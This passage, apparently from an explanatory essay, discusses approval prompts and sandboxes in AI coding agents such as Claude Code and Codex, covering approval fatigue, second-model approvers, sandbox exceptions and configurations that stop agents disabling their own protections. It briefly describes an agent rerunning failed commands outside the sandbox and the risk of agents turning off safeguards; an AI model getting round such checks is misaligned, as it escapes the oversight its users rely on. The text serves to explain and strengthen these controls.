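Many harnesses fill the remaining gap by asking the user to approve actions. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy by what a person still approves. At the fourth level, the agent runs commands and the person approves individual commands or risky steps. At the fifth, the person sees only the outcome, such as a finished pull request. Someone at the fourth level who approves every request without reading it is in effect working at the fifth.

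People tend to stop reading requests that are almost always harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Codex made a median of 108 tool calls when it added a feature to an existing project. If one call in ten needed approval, a developer who ran ten such tasks would answer about 108 requests a day. This estimate doesn't measure how carefully people read, but it is doubtful that they could judge each command well at that rate.

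Sandboxes can reduce how often agents ask users for approval, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents this as one purpose of the company's sandbox. In one of its two sandbox modes, Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically, because the operating system already limits what they can do. Users can then focus on requests that go beyond those limits. Codex's suggested setup for local work similarly lets the agent write in the workspace and ask for approval when it needs more. A second model can answer these requests in place of the user. That prevents fatigue, but it replaces a firm limit with a model's judgment for the riskiest actions.

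People are also tempted to switch off limits that block legitimate work. Some programs don't run in a sandbox, and a user who has lost an hour to a failing build may disable the sandbox entirely. Claude Code offers smaller exceptions, such as write access to one more directory or permission for one more domain. These keep the rest of the sandbox in place, just as a one-line "unsafe" block in Rust leaves the checks on everywhere else. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code can also ask to repeat it outside, through a parameter with "dangerously" in its name. Depending on the permission mode, the user, a second model or nobody has to approve the request, so the warning in the name helps only in modes where someone reviews it.

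It is safer to prevent the agent from turning off its own protections. A project's own settings can't turn off Claude Code's file limits, so a downloaded project can't remove them, and a company can forbid rerunning commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration file for its own staff that permits only two modes, one in which Codex can read files and one in which it can also write to the workspace. Developers can choose either mode but can't run Codex without a sandbox. Commands can reach expected internet domains but need approval to reach unfamiliar ones.
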